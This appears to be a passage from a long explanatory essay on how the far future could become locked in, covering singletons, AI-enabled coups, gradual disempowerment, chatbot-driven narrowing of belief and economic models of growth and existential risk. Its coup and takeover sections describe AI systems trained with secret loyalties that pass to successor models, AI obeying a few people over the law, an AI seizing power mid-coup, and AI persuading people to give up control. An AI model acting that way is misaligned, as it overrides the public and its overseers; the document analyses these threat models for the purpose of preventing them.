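Much of the argument assumes an institution with no serious military or economic rival. Bostrom uses the term **singleton** for a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. The decision-maker could be a dictator, a democratic world government or an AI.

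A singleton has no rivals, so it can take precautions that slow its growth without risking defeat. Suppose constant testing and a ban on risky inventions reduce a country's annual growth from 2% to 1.9%. A rival that started with an economy of the same size and took no precautions would have an economy 2.7 times as large after 1,000 years and 135 times as large after 5,000. The cautious country would have to abandon its precautions or risk defeat.

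A singleton could also watch everybody. By one estimate, computing power roughly equal to a human brain's cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, a constant AI observer for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times the world's economic output. But the price of computing has historically fallen at least sixfold every decade. Three more such decades would reduce the annual cost to about $3 trillion, which a much richer world could easily pay.

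They think much less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it didn't control. It might tolerate a lot of dissent, because its critics couldn't overthrow it.

Natural disasters would be a smaller problem. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly because dust could block sunlight and ruin harvests. Machines don't need food and could run on nuclear power until the sky cleared. Beings from another civilisation might eventually defeat a singleton, but the cited models suggest that humanity would probably not meet any for billions of years.

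Robin Hanson thinks competition is more likely to continue. As Karnofsky describes the objection, rival societies of digital people could still attack and threaten one another, so no government could keep things as they were. Karnofsky agrees that technology is less likely to end competition than to end ageing, natural disasters or a government's inability to monitor its people. But he suggests competition might still end if the first country to automate research gained the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months, if the great powers divided the galaxy by treaty, or if settlements in space were much easier to defend than to attack.

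Hanson's objection weakens the case that a government could become permanent, but it doesn't remove the danger of a permanent bad state. He expects the competition that prevents a permanent government to also fill the world with beings who work almost all the time just to survive, because the population would grow until there was little to spare. Any group that chose a more leisurely life would lose ground to the others. Governments might rise and fall constantly, but nobody could change how people lived.

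Karnofsky describes a third kind of future, in which neither rulers nor competition determine the outcome and people remain free to change direction. He thinks people might have to protect that freedom deliberately, perhaps by enforcing some diversity or even randomness. He believes this century could be the most important even if nothing becomes locked in, because it may be the last chance to shape the transition from a world run by humans to one run by something very different.

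### What is possible and what is likely

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that extreme stability is feasible, not that it will happen. They consider their arguments about storing information and resisting disruption solid, but they are less sure that anyone could build AI whose goals never change. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and say the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

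Whether anyone would build such a society depends on politics. Many past rulers would have liked to control the future, and AGI would give future rulers new reasons to try. If it made political and technological change ten times as fast, for example, a ruler would face a century of upheaval in a decade. She might have to make her government far more stable just to stay in office for life. Once she had paid for the surveillance and the loyal machines, she could extend her rule at little extra cost.

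AGI could also help rivals lock in an agreement. Countries often fail to reach good bargains because they don't trust each other to keep them. They might jointly build AI systems to enforce a treaty and give those systems control of their weapons. Such a treaty could prevent a terrible war, but a badly drafted one could bind their descendants for as long as the systems lasted.

However, most people may not want to set up a government they could never change, even one that shared their present values. Countries would also struggle to agree on one. And if people tend to reach similar moral conclusions after enough thought, different beginnings might still lead to much the same future.

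The probability of a permanent bad government is much lower than the probability that one is possible. Suppose there is a 60% chance that extreme stability is feasible, a 30% chance that some group then gains enough power to impose it, and a 30% chance that this group would use it to preserve terrible values. The overall chance is about 5%. These numbers are illustrative, and the last two could change greatly depending on what governments do. A 5% chance of losing the whole future would be an excellent reason to act, but someone who heard only that extreme stability was feasible might think the risk was much higher.

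Karnofsky adds that the risk of lock-in accumulates over time. An open society could close in any year, and once closed, it might need only a few years to remove every chance of reopening. Even a small risk makes lock-in almost certain eventually if it stays constant from year to year, so a society can stay open indefinitely only if it keeps reducing that risk.

### How much of the future this century could settle

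In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that change in the past doesn't guarantee change in the future. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always ends up in one slot. MacAskill is responding to people who think history is so changeable that, in the very long run, the effects of anything they do now will "wash out", unless it prevents human extinction.

He agrees with Finnveden and his co-authors about governments that use AGI to enforce their rules, and adds several other ways in which values could persist:

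- **Immortal rulers.** If Stalin could have copied his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with himself.
- **Designed citizens.** A dictator who could choose the values of new AIs and children would not need to spy on them, because they would never want to rebel.
- **Changes to oneself.** A religious fanatic might make himself unable to doubt his faith, or a party member might do the same to prove her loyalty.
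- **Settlement of space.** If a star system is easy to defend, the first group to reach it might keep it indefinitely.

The argument about designed citizens is the most worrying because what it describes could happen without a dictator. Loving parents might choose children who shared all their moral beliefs. If every generation had done that, people today might still accept slavery. MacAskill thinks moral progress may depend on new people growing up without tight control over their values, and a society could lose that source of progress without noticing.

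His argument about immortality is weaker by itself. Sandberg's estimate of four extra years suggests that living forever would do little for a dictator who still had to fear his generals. A Stalin surrounded by copies of himself would be safer, but only if the copies stayed loyal. Each would have inherited his ambition and his suspicion of everyone around him, and Finnveden and his co-authors warn that copies of a human mind could conflict because each might care most about its own happiness.

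The argument about space depends on whether attackers or defenders would have the military advantage, which nobody can test. On Earth, castles and trenches protected defenders until attackers developed better weapons. MacAskill thinks technology could eventually reach a point where no better weapons remain to be found. If defenders had the advantage then, they might keep it forever. If attackers had it, the result might be endless war or a single winner.

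These examples also show why it can be misleading to call a state permanent only if nobody can change it. An immortal dictator could free his subjects at any moment, but if he never wants to, they are as trapped as if he couldn't. MacAskill therefore prefers to ask how much an event changes what people should expect in the very long run. An event can matter in this way even if society keeps changing afterwards. If China rather than the United States became dominant after superintelligence arrived, its institutions might develop for thousands of years without ever resembling the ones the United States would have built.

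He applies the same test to extinction, which people usually regard as the clearest example of a permanent outcome. If humans died out, he thinks there is a better than even chance that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation, and about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of space if none did. If both chances are 50%, this region would remain empty in only a quarter of cases. Extinction would still be permanent for humans. But if another civilisation would probably replace ours, anyone who can't say which would be better should also be unsure how much humanity's survival matters in the very long run.

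MacAskill estimates that events this century will reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If the standard deviation today were 30 on some scale, cutting the variance by a third would lower it to about 24.5, so most of the uncertainty would remain. The estimate is his own judgement rather than the result of a model, and he says he is not confident that the events he describes will happen.

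The estimate could still be too high. It rests partly on AGI arriving soon, and MacAskill cites a Metaculus forecast that gave a 77% chance of this by 2045. It also assumes that some of the new methods of control will work almost perfectly, although engineers have never built a complex system that ran for even 1,000 years without human repair. But rulers could start with imperfect methods if each period of secure rule lets them prepare a longer one, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity".

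MacAskill thinks some people may already be in a position to start such a process, and suggests that even the American founders might have done so in 1787. If the United States leads the development of superintelligence, and AI systems then enforce institutions based on its Constitution, some of the founders' values could last for an extremely long time, although they knew nothing of computers. A would-be tyrant could do the same with worse values. So if people wait for proof that permanent rule is possible before they try to prevent it, someone may already have gained enough power to stop them.

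## How people could lose control of their future

A would-be tyrant could take control in a coup, but people could also lose control without anyone planning it. Machines might outperform people at their jobs or look after them too well, or people might all come to think alike. Each of these would take away a different kind of freedom, so a safeguard against one may not prevent another.

### Seizure of power by a few

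In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin quotes a Chinese proverb, "The sky is high, the emperor is far away." An emperor could not watch everyone, and the officials he relied on diluted his orders, so some people always lived in practical freedom, though others were robbed by local strongmen. Modern transport made distance less of a limit on rulers, which Buterin thinks partly explains the totalitarian empires of the 1940s. He expects AI to remove the limit on how many people a ruler can watch. A government could then let a protest go ahead, identify everyone who came, and quietly arrest them later.

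AI could also replace a ruler's helpers. Buterin notes that OpenAI served over 100 million customers with 500 employees, and fears that similar tools could let a 500-person elite, or even a board of five, control a country. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 for 16 million people. With OpenAI's ratio of staff to customers, it would have had 80. This comparison exaggerates the danger, because OpenAI's customers wanted its service, and the company relied on thousands of people elsewhere to make chips and run data centres. A dictator would have to automate that work too, or keep the people who do it loyal.

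Helpers matter because they can refuse, as Soviet troops did during the failed coup of 1991. They can also expose a plot. If a coup needs 1,000 people and each independently has a 1% chance of giving it away, the chance that it stays secret is about 0.004%. If it needs only ten people, the chance is about 90%.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought examined how a small group might use AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. Combined with Buterin's argument, the route looks like this:

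1. A few people control AI that can do the work of soldiers, officials and military planners.
2. Governments give this AI jobs in which people used to be able to refuse orders.
3. The AI obeys those few people instead of the law (the weakest link).
4. They seize power before anyone with comparable AI can stop them.
5. AI surveillance finds their opponents before they can regroup.

A head of state might openly demand military AI that obeys only him. Or someone at an AI company might secretly train a system to be loyal to them, and that system might pass the loyalty on to the AI it helps build. Forethought's "AI-Enabled Coups" also warns that a company's leaders could keep the strongest systems to themselves and gain hacking and strategy skills that nobody else has.

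The third step is the weakest because the plotters need AI that will break the law for them but never turn against them. Engineers can't yet guarantee that kind of obedience, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. This should deter a sensible plotter, but it does little to protect everyone else, because an AI that betrayed the plotters halfway through a coup might keep the power for itself. The public is safe only if the AI refuses to help at all, so Davidson and his co-authors want companies to train AI to refuse, outsiders to check it for hidden loyalties, and several independent groups to have access to the strongest systems.

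Buterin doubts that power would stay divided without constant effort. On the computers that run the Ethereum network, the share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from over 70% to under 45% only because people worked to stop any one program from dominating. If the strongest AI can improve itself, it may pull ahead before anyone can restore the balance.

A coup threatens people's power to remove their ruler. A vote gives them that power only if soldiers and officials will enforce the result, so a country could keep holding elections after its citizens had lost that power.

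### Gradual disempowerment

When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. People have this kind of power when an organisation needs their work. If AI had been able to do the staff's jobs, the board could have ignored them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) warns that people everywhere could lose this kind of power. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and because none of them can work without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and workers have received about 60% of its output for over a century. Companies supply coffee because people can pay for it, and most people have the money because somebody needs their work.

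1. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly all work, including making decisions.
2. Companies and states that keep relying on people lose to those that don't.
3. Wages dwindle, and governments live on taxes from AI profits and need few human soldiers or officials.
4. Institutions lose their main reason to serve people.
5. People see this happening but fail to use their remaining power to stop it (the weakest link).
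6. They can no longer influence what happens to them, and may not be able to afford food or land.

People could lose control of their future simply because each company or ministry does what works best for it at the time, even if nobody plots and no AI rebels.

The best evidence for the fourth step comes from "rentier states", which live largely on oil or similar income. Their governments need little tax, so they have less reason to listen to taxpayers, and they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues think that investment in education, which even autocrats need for a skilled workforce, helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. But Norway has enormous oil wealth and is one of the world's most democratic countries. It was a democracy before it found the oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall. Norway is only a partial test, though,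 because most Norwegians still work outside the oil industry and pay taxes, so the state still needs them.

People might become richer while losing control. If they began with all of the economy's income, and their income doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, they would end up with 2% of the total. Kulveit and his co-authors call this "relative disempowerment", and compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are flourishing in some ways but who have little influence over the states they live in.

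Disempowerment becomes "absolute" if machines outbid people for things they need. If the price of land rose fourfold while people's incomes doubled, they could afford only half as much land. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and his co-authors cite, estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040. This is one man's judgement, and most of the steps above would have to happen very fast for him to be right.

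One objection is that voters would tax the AI companies and share out the money. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recommends something similar. Much of the protection it proposes comes late in the process, from managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people can meet their basic needs. But Kulveit and his co-authors warn that these payments would make people depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. They also expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

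That reply shows why sharing the money might fail, but not that it would. Tobacco companies delayed regulation for a long time, yet many countries now tax cigarettes heavily and ban smoking indoors. If voters acted while the government still needed their work and taxes, they could write their share of AI profits into law. The arrangement would be safest if people owned the assets themselves, because a government can cut a payment more easily than it can confiscate property. But even ownership might not be enough, since England's landed aristocrats kept their estates during the Industrial Revolution and still lost power to the new industrialists.

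Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the theory treats people as onlookers and includes many processes that reinforce the loss of control but almost none that resist it. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots against threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's resistance includes hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt AI training data, and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Jedlička also expects countries to differ, since the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese government controls its companies more tightly. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI could cause social upheaval before the AI arrives.

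He is right that resistance is likely, but his examples don't show that it would succeed. The machine-breakers won little that lasted. The writers won limits on the use of AI after a 148-day strike, because the studios still needed their scripts. This supports part of Kulveit's argument, since a strike works only while an employer needs the strikers. Bargaining power is the freedom that people lose on this route, and they would have to use it to secure other protections before it ran out. Differences between countries might help if some kept their people in charge and still prospered, but they might make matters worse if the countries that handed most control to AI became the strongest.

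### Dependence on kindly machines

Buterin thinks that even if AI is friendly and keeps serving people extremely well, they will probably become pets, like the humans in Banks's Culture novels.

1. Companies build superintelligent AI that wants people to live well.
2. People let it make more and more decisions, because it makes them better.
3. Competition or persuasion removes humans from the decisions they had meant to keep (the weakest link).
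4. People lose the knowledge and skills they would need to take charge again.

Buterin thinks the arrangement in *Star Trek*, where humans command ships with very capable computers, is unstable. A civilisation that insisted on human captains would lose to one that let the computers fly the ships. The computers might also persuade people to give up control. Buterin asks readers whether, if they were the legal slave of an eight-year-old, they could persuade the child to sign a paper setting them free. He thinks they could, though he hasn't tested this.

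The third step is weak because a kind AI might choose not to rule. A good parent lets an adult daughter make her own mistakes, even if the parent could run her life better than she does. Similarly, AI that cared about human freedom could prevent wars and murders but leave other decisions to people. If it had no serious rivals, competition would not force it to take more control.

People would then be free if freedom means that nobody interferes with them. But the philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. By that standard, humans who governed themselves only because a machine allowed it would also be unfree.

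A useful test of whether people control their future is whether they can leave, and the Culture only partly passes. Any citizen may go, but the writer Gavin Leech, whom Buterin quotes, notes that this can mean joining an old-fashioned and less free civilisation. One person's departure also gives those who stay no more say in how the Culture runs. For a whole society, leaving would mean switching off or overruling the machines and still being able to live decently.

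People could lose that ability long before superintelligence. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found a growth fell from about 28% before it was introduced to 22% afterwards. The study did not assign doctors to the AI at random, so something else may have caused part of the fall, but it shows how hospitals could measure dependence. Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, discuss the same danger of over-relying on automated systems, and why learning and thinking for oneself may matter more as AI improves.

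Buterin's long-term solution is for people to merge with AI. He would begin with tools that keep a person involved throughout, such as picture editors in which an artist and an AI take turns improving a draft. Brain-computer interfaces would come next, and could cut the time it takes to exchange information with a machine from seconds to milliseconds. Later, people might improve their brains biologically or upload their minds to computers. He thinks this could be safer than building separate AI, because people who took part in every decision would have less reason to hand the planning over to a machine. It would also give developers something to build, whereas the safety movement mostly tells them to stop.

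He concedes that the changes are irreversible, that they may give powerful people an even greater advantage, and that a device that can read and write thoughts is dangerous in the wrong hands. He would therefore like an open-source movement focused on security to lead the work, instead of companies with secret designs. That would help with hidden flaws, but it would not make the devices affordable or protect someone whose employer insisted on one.

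Speed is a more basic difficulty. Buterin imagines AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, so one second of human thought would feel to it like nearly 17 minutes. A faster connection would not speed up the brain, so the machine half of a merged mind would spend most of its time waiting. Buterin's point about competition then applies to merging too, because minds that skipped the slow human part would outperform those that kept it. People could avoid this by replacing the brain entirely, by uploading, but many would doubt that the result was still them. Buterin likes uploading because people could protect themselves by keeping backups, but anyone who stole a backup would have a person in their power.

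Merging with AI might still be better than becoming its pets, particularly if AI is only somewhat faster than people. But people would still need rules that restrain competition, and if they could agree on such rules, they might not need to merge.

### The narrowing of belief

People could keep their votes, jobs and skills and still lose the ability to change their minds. Kulveit and his co-authors describe a small example of how AI can recycle ideas. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the data that companies use to train AI. Models from other companies will now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

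Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, suggest that the same could happen to people's beliefs:

1. People reveal their beliefs when they talk to a chatbot.
2. A company trains the next version of the chatbot on what they said.
3. The chatbot repeats the popular beliefs to everyone.
4. People mistake this for independent confirmation and become more confident.
5. The echo grows until it drowns out what people learn elsewhere (the weakest link).

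They first tested the idea with a mathematical model in which a group of *N* members, one AI and *N* − 1 people, tries to estimate an unknown number. Each person regularly makes a slightly inaccurate measurement. The AI combines everyone's stated beliefs, giving each a weight *a*, where 1 would mean full trust. Each person then combines their own measurements with the AI's answer, giving it a weight *b*. People don't realise that the answer already contains their own belief, so they count it twice.

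Each round trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the confidence from this echo by (*N* − 1) × *a* × *b*. The table shows the result for 100 people and one AI when both weights are equal.

| Trust in each direction | Echo multiplies by | Size of the echo after five round trips, starting from 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1,024 |

Each new set of measurements adds the same amount of evidence. If the echo's multiplier is greater than 1, the echo soon outweighs that evidence, and the group becomes certain of whatever its early errors suggested. In 15 simulations with a multiplier of 1.1, the group settled on a wrong number every time. With a multiplier of 0.9, it moved towards the truth.

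The proof is less alarming than it sounds, because "wrong" means only that the group doesn't reach exactly the right number. People estimating a mountain's height might become permanently certain of a figure that is one centimetre out. The condition may not be met even in a country of millions, because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people trust each individual less as a group grows, and may pay more attention to five friends than to a poll of five million strangers. The people in the model never talk to one another or check a fact, and the AI's only information is what they tell it.

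The second test used language models in place of people. The researchers gave 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, opinions from a Reddit forum on four subjects, including falling populations and the legacy of the US Supreme Court judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg. Another copy, playing an expert, read all the opinions and broadcast a summary. The 100 copies then revised their views, with instructions on how far to trust the expert. On a scale from 0 to 1, the group moved close to 0.1 or 0.9 on every subject. The average opinion about Ginsburg rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds.

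The experiment shows how one trusted summary can pull a divided group to an extreme. But the participants were all copies of the same model, so they probably shared its habits, and they received no new evidence. Real people can also be stubborn or lose interest by the two-hundredth summary.

For evidence about real people, Qiu and his co-authors used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. After removing likely automated messages, they extracted the ideas people mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with related ideas on nearby branches. They focused on the 2.5% of ideas most closely related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how far apart on the tree two randomly chosen ideas tended to be.

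| Question | Result for moral, political and religious ideas |
| --- | --- |
| Did diversity fall over time? | It fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5 |
| Did the trend turn downwards when a new version arrived? | Yes, for all three new versions they could test |
| Did heavy users' ideas become less diverse after new versions arrived? | Probably, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.07) |

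For the last question, they studied the most active 1% of users and allowed for differences in language, timing and other factors. They repeated the analysis with other measures and sets of messages. All six versions pointed towards less diversity, but only two were statistically significant. The six also drew on the same conversations, so they aren't separate confirmations.

These results don't show that anyone's beliefs changed. Someone who asks a chatbot about fewer political subjects may hold the same opinions as before, or may have found the chatbot more useful for something else. A new version could also change what people ask because it has different abilities. OpenAI said the main training data for its GPT-3.5 models ended in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, so those versions could have learned from ChatGPT users only through later fine-tuning. Qiu and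 his co-authors call their evidence preliminary. They suggest a better test, in which a browser extension would alter chatbot answers for randomly chosen people.

There is also some evidence that AI can loosen fixed beliefs. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that a conversation with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The AI worked by presenting facts that answered each person's reasons for the belief. A chatbot that can do this could keep a society open-minded or move everyone towards its owner's opinions. The outcome depends largely on how many independent chatbots people use and whether those chatbots learn from sources other than their users.

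This route has the weakest evidence of the four, but it would be the hardest to notice. People usually know when they have lost a vote or a job, but if they stop encountering other opinions, they may feel that they have found the truth.

### Traps that don't need AI

In *Evolution of the polycrisis*, Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024) looked for dangers of this kind across modern life. They began with the biologists' idea of an evolutionary trap, in which behaviour that used to help an animal harms it after its surroundings change. *Evolution and sustainability*, an overview of related research, gives the example of seabirds that eat floating plastic. The researchers looked for possible human equivalents through participatory mapping, in which a group proposes, discusses and sorts the possibilities together. They identified 14 traps and judged that most were already becoming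 hard to reverse.

One way people could lose control of their future is through simplification. Farmers grow far more food by concentrating on a few very productive crops, but a single disease or drought can then do much more damage. In the 1840s, many poor families in Ireland lived almost entirely on one variety of potato. When a blight destroyed the crop, about a million people died. Each family had chosen sensibly, because no other crop fed so many people from so little land.

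People could also lose control of their future through short-termism. Suppose a flood barrier would cost a city $1 billion now and prevent $5 billion of damage in 20 years. A mayor who faces an election in two years would have to raise taxes to build it and would get no credit when the flood came. A rival who promised to cut taxes might well win, and the citizens would then fail to protect their own future even though their votes count.

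Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues also found that the traps often reinforce one another. For example, a short-sighted government is less likely to pay farmers to grow a wider range of crops. The list depends on its makers' judgement, and another group might have produced ten traps or 20. Most of the entries are not traps in the strict sense, because they are hard to reverse rather than impossible. Ireland's farmers did eventually change what they grew, and cities do build flood barriers, though often after a flood. The list is most useful as a reminder that people can lose control through many ordinary decisions, even without a tyrant or a superintelligence.

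### Early signs

People could watch for each kind of loss while they still have the power to respond. Kulveit and his co-authors propose several economic, cultural and political measures, and others follow from the steps described above.

| Freedom | What to measure | Why the measure could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A vote that counts | How many people would have to cooperate before a ruler could use force, and how many independent groups have the strongest AI | A secret loyalty would not show up |
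| Bargaining power | Workers' share of national income, the share of taxes that comes from wages, and how much AI systems spend without supervision | Wages may rise before they collapse |
| The ability to leave | How well hospitals, power grids and offices work in drills with the AI switched off | Managers may choose easy days for the drills |
| The ability to change one's mind | Whether people who use a chatbot, in randomised trials, still change their opinions when they see good evidence against them | People may also agree because the evidence is good |

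The warning about wages comes from an economic model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. While machines can do only some tasks, the tasks left to people limit how much the economy can produce, so the people who do them can earn more. Once few such tasks are left, so many workers compete for them that wages collapse, even before machines can do everything. A government that waited for wages to fall might act too late. The share of taxes that comes from wages could be an earlier warning sign, because it can shrink while wages are still rising.

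Nobody knows how far any of these numbers could fall before people could no longer recover. Records from before the change would at least make a fall easier to recognise. Economists have measured workers' share of income for over a century, but few hospitals or governments have tested how well they would manage without AI. They could start now, while most of their staff still remember how to work without it.

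## Whether faster progress raises or lowers the total risk

If technology advanced more slowly, people would have more time to run such tests and act on the results. But they would also face nuclear weapons and other existing dangers for longer. Whether slower progress raises or lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe depends on which effect is larger.

### Risk from waiting and risk from change

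**Exposure risk** builds up with time. Each year that countries keep nuclear weapons, for example, there is some chance that one of them starts a nuclear war. **Transition risk** comes from making a change, such as switching on the first superintelligence, and people face it once, however long they waited beforehand. Bostrom drew this distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called transition risk "step risk". *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* credits the term "transition risk" to Ord.

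Faster progress can reduce the risk from existing dangers and increase the risk from new technology. Suppose that existing weapons carry a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe every year until a safe superintelligence removes the danger. The chance of catastrophe from those weapons is about 18% if the superintelligence takes 200 years to build, and about 10% if it takes 100. Suppose also that the attempt to build it has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if people go slowly, and a 15% chance if they hurry. The total risk is then about 22% on the slow path and 23% on the fast one.

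Small changes in these invented numbers reverse the answer.

| Exposure risk per year | Transition risk when slow | Transition risk when fast | Total when slow | Total when fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 5% | 15% | 22% | 23% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 12% | 22% | 20% |
| 0.15% | 5% | 15% | 30% | 27% |
| 0.05% | 5% | 15% | 14% | 19% |

Nobody can estimate the real numbers this precisely, so the example is a reason to distrust anyone who is sure that either speed or caution is safer. It also shows that a short pause adds much less risk than a century of slow progress. Two extra years of exposure at 0.1% a year add only about 0.2%, so a two-year pause would be worthwhile if it cut the transition risk by much more than that.

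### A model in which speed brings safety

The most careful argument that faster progress lowers the total risk comes from an economic model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024). The paper starts with a simple version in which the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is, and civilisation has to pass through each level of technology once. If one level carries a risk of 0.1% a year and lasts 50 years, the total risk from that level is about 5%. If progress is twice as fast, the level lasts 25 years and the risk falls to about 2.5%.

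The total risk, *X*, is the sum of the yearly risks over all future years, and the chance that civilisation survives is *e* to the power −*X*. If *X* is 0.4, the chance is 67%. Doubling the speed of progress at every level of technology halves *X* to 0.2 and raises the chance to 82%. If *X* is infinite because the yearly risk never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain at any ordinary speed, and a temporary burst of progress can't make it more likely.

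Permanent stagnation makes catastrophe eventually certain in this model, because the yearly risk stays where it was when progress stopped. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than it is now, but people would face the same nuclear standoffs and biological dangers again and could not expect to be lucky every time. In *The Risks of Stagnation*, Aschenbrenner summed up his view as "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

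This is a good argument against stopping forever, but it has much less bearing on a pause. The simple version also gives no reason to expect the yearly risk to fall, a gap Thorstad found in most accounts of the time of perils.

### Why richer societies might buy more safety

The second version of the model supplies a reason. A planner decides each year how much consumption to give up for safety, for instance by banning a risky method of production or paying to detect new diseases early. The yearly risk then rises and falls like this:

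1. Each advance in technology makes people richer, but also makes the world more dangerous if nobody responds.
2. At first people are poor enough that extra consumption is worth more to them than extra safety. They adopt every new technology, and the risk rises.
3. As they grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their wellbeing, and they have better lives to lose.
4. Eventually it becomes worth giving up some consumption to reduce the risk. The sacrifice grows as they get richer, and the risk falls.

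Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought that inequality first rises and then falls as a country develops. Other economists have proposed a similar curve for pollution.

In their formula, the yearly risk is proportional to *A*<sup>α</sup>*x*<sup>β</sup>, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy. In their main example α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling the level of technology doubles the risk, and halving the share consumed cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology and spent the entire gain on safety would consume as much as before and face half the risk.

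In one simulation, technology improves by 2% a year from 1949, and by 2024 the risk to civilisation's survival is about 0.1% a year. The risk begins to fall roughly 25 years later, and civilisation's chance of surviving from 2024 onwards is about 65%. A sudden leap in 2024 to the technology of 2034 raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people skip ten dangerous years.

That would be an enormous benefit if the model were right, but it would disappear if a little carelessness during the same leap raised the risk of one dangerous transition from 10% to 11%.

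A second benefit of acceleration in the model is that people who expect to be much richer have more to lose, so they take more care even before the wealth arrives.

However, with these numbers the risk eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. People also devote a growing share of what they could produce to safety, and the share left for consumption shrinks towards zero. They still become richer, because technology improves faster than that share shrinks.

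No society has come close to doing this. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk, or about 0.0001% of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the relevant spending, since regulations also cost money and many safety measures have several purposes. Even so, people in the model take the danger far more seriously than we do.

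The paper therefore gives little support to accelerationists who oppose regulation. In the second version of its model, growth makes people safer largely because it leads them to accept severe rules sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make this point themselves, saying that if Andreessen is right to oppose heavy regulation, it is not for any reason in their paper.

### What breaks the result

Whether faster growth raises or lowers the total risk depends largely on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. If γ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, civilisation has a chance of lasting survival only if γ is greater than 1, because otherwise people never become willing to give up enough consumption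 for safety. When γ is below 1, faster growth can bring the catastrophe sooner. They use 1.5, which they regard as a central estimate from earlier research.

They also assume that people can always reduce the risk by holding their consumption steady and spending all further gains on safety. If technology becomes dangerous faster than that spending can make it safe, no policy short of giving up consumption altogether can prevent a catastrophe. Aschenbrenner acknowledged a similar possibility in an early draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*.

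Another condition is that protective measures keep up when technology accelerates. Suppose the danger from technology grows with the square root of time, while safety policies on a fixed timetable divide it by the square of time. The total risk is then finite. If faster progress makes the danger grow with time to the power of 1.5 and the safety policies don't speed up, the total risk grows without limit and catastrophe is certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner include an example of this kind, and it is a strong argument for choosing which technologies to speed up.

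The planner in the model also has no enemies. In a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader objected that countries may develop dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. The Cold War supports this. Between 1949 and 1986, Americans and Soviet citizens became far richer, but the world's stockpile of nuclear warheads grew from a few hundred to about 70,000. It has since fallen by more than 80%, mostly because the two sides stopped being enemies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can overturn their result, and cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments do far too little about existential risk even by ordinary cost-benefit standards.

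AI might also take over the planner's job. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adapts the same formula to a world that AI runs. Such an AI could account for the risks of growth, but if its values became fixed before it learned of those risks, it might underestimate them and take no precautions.

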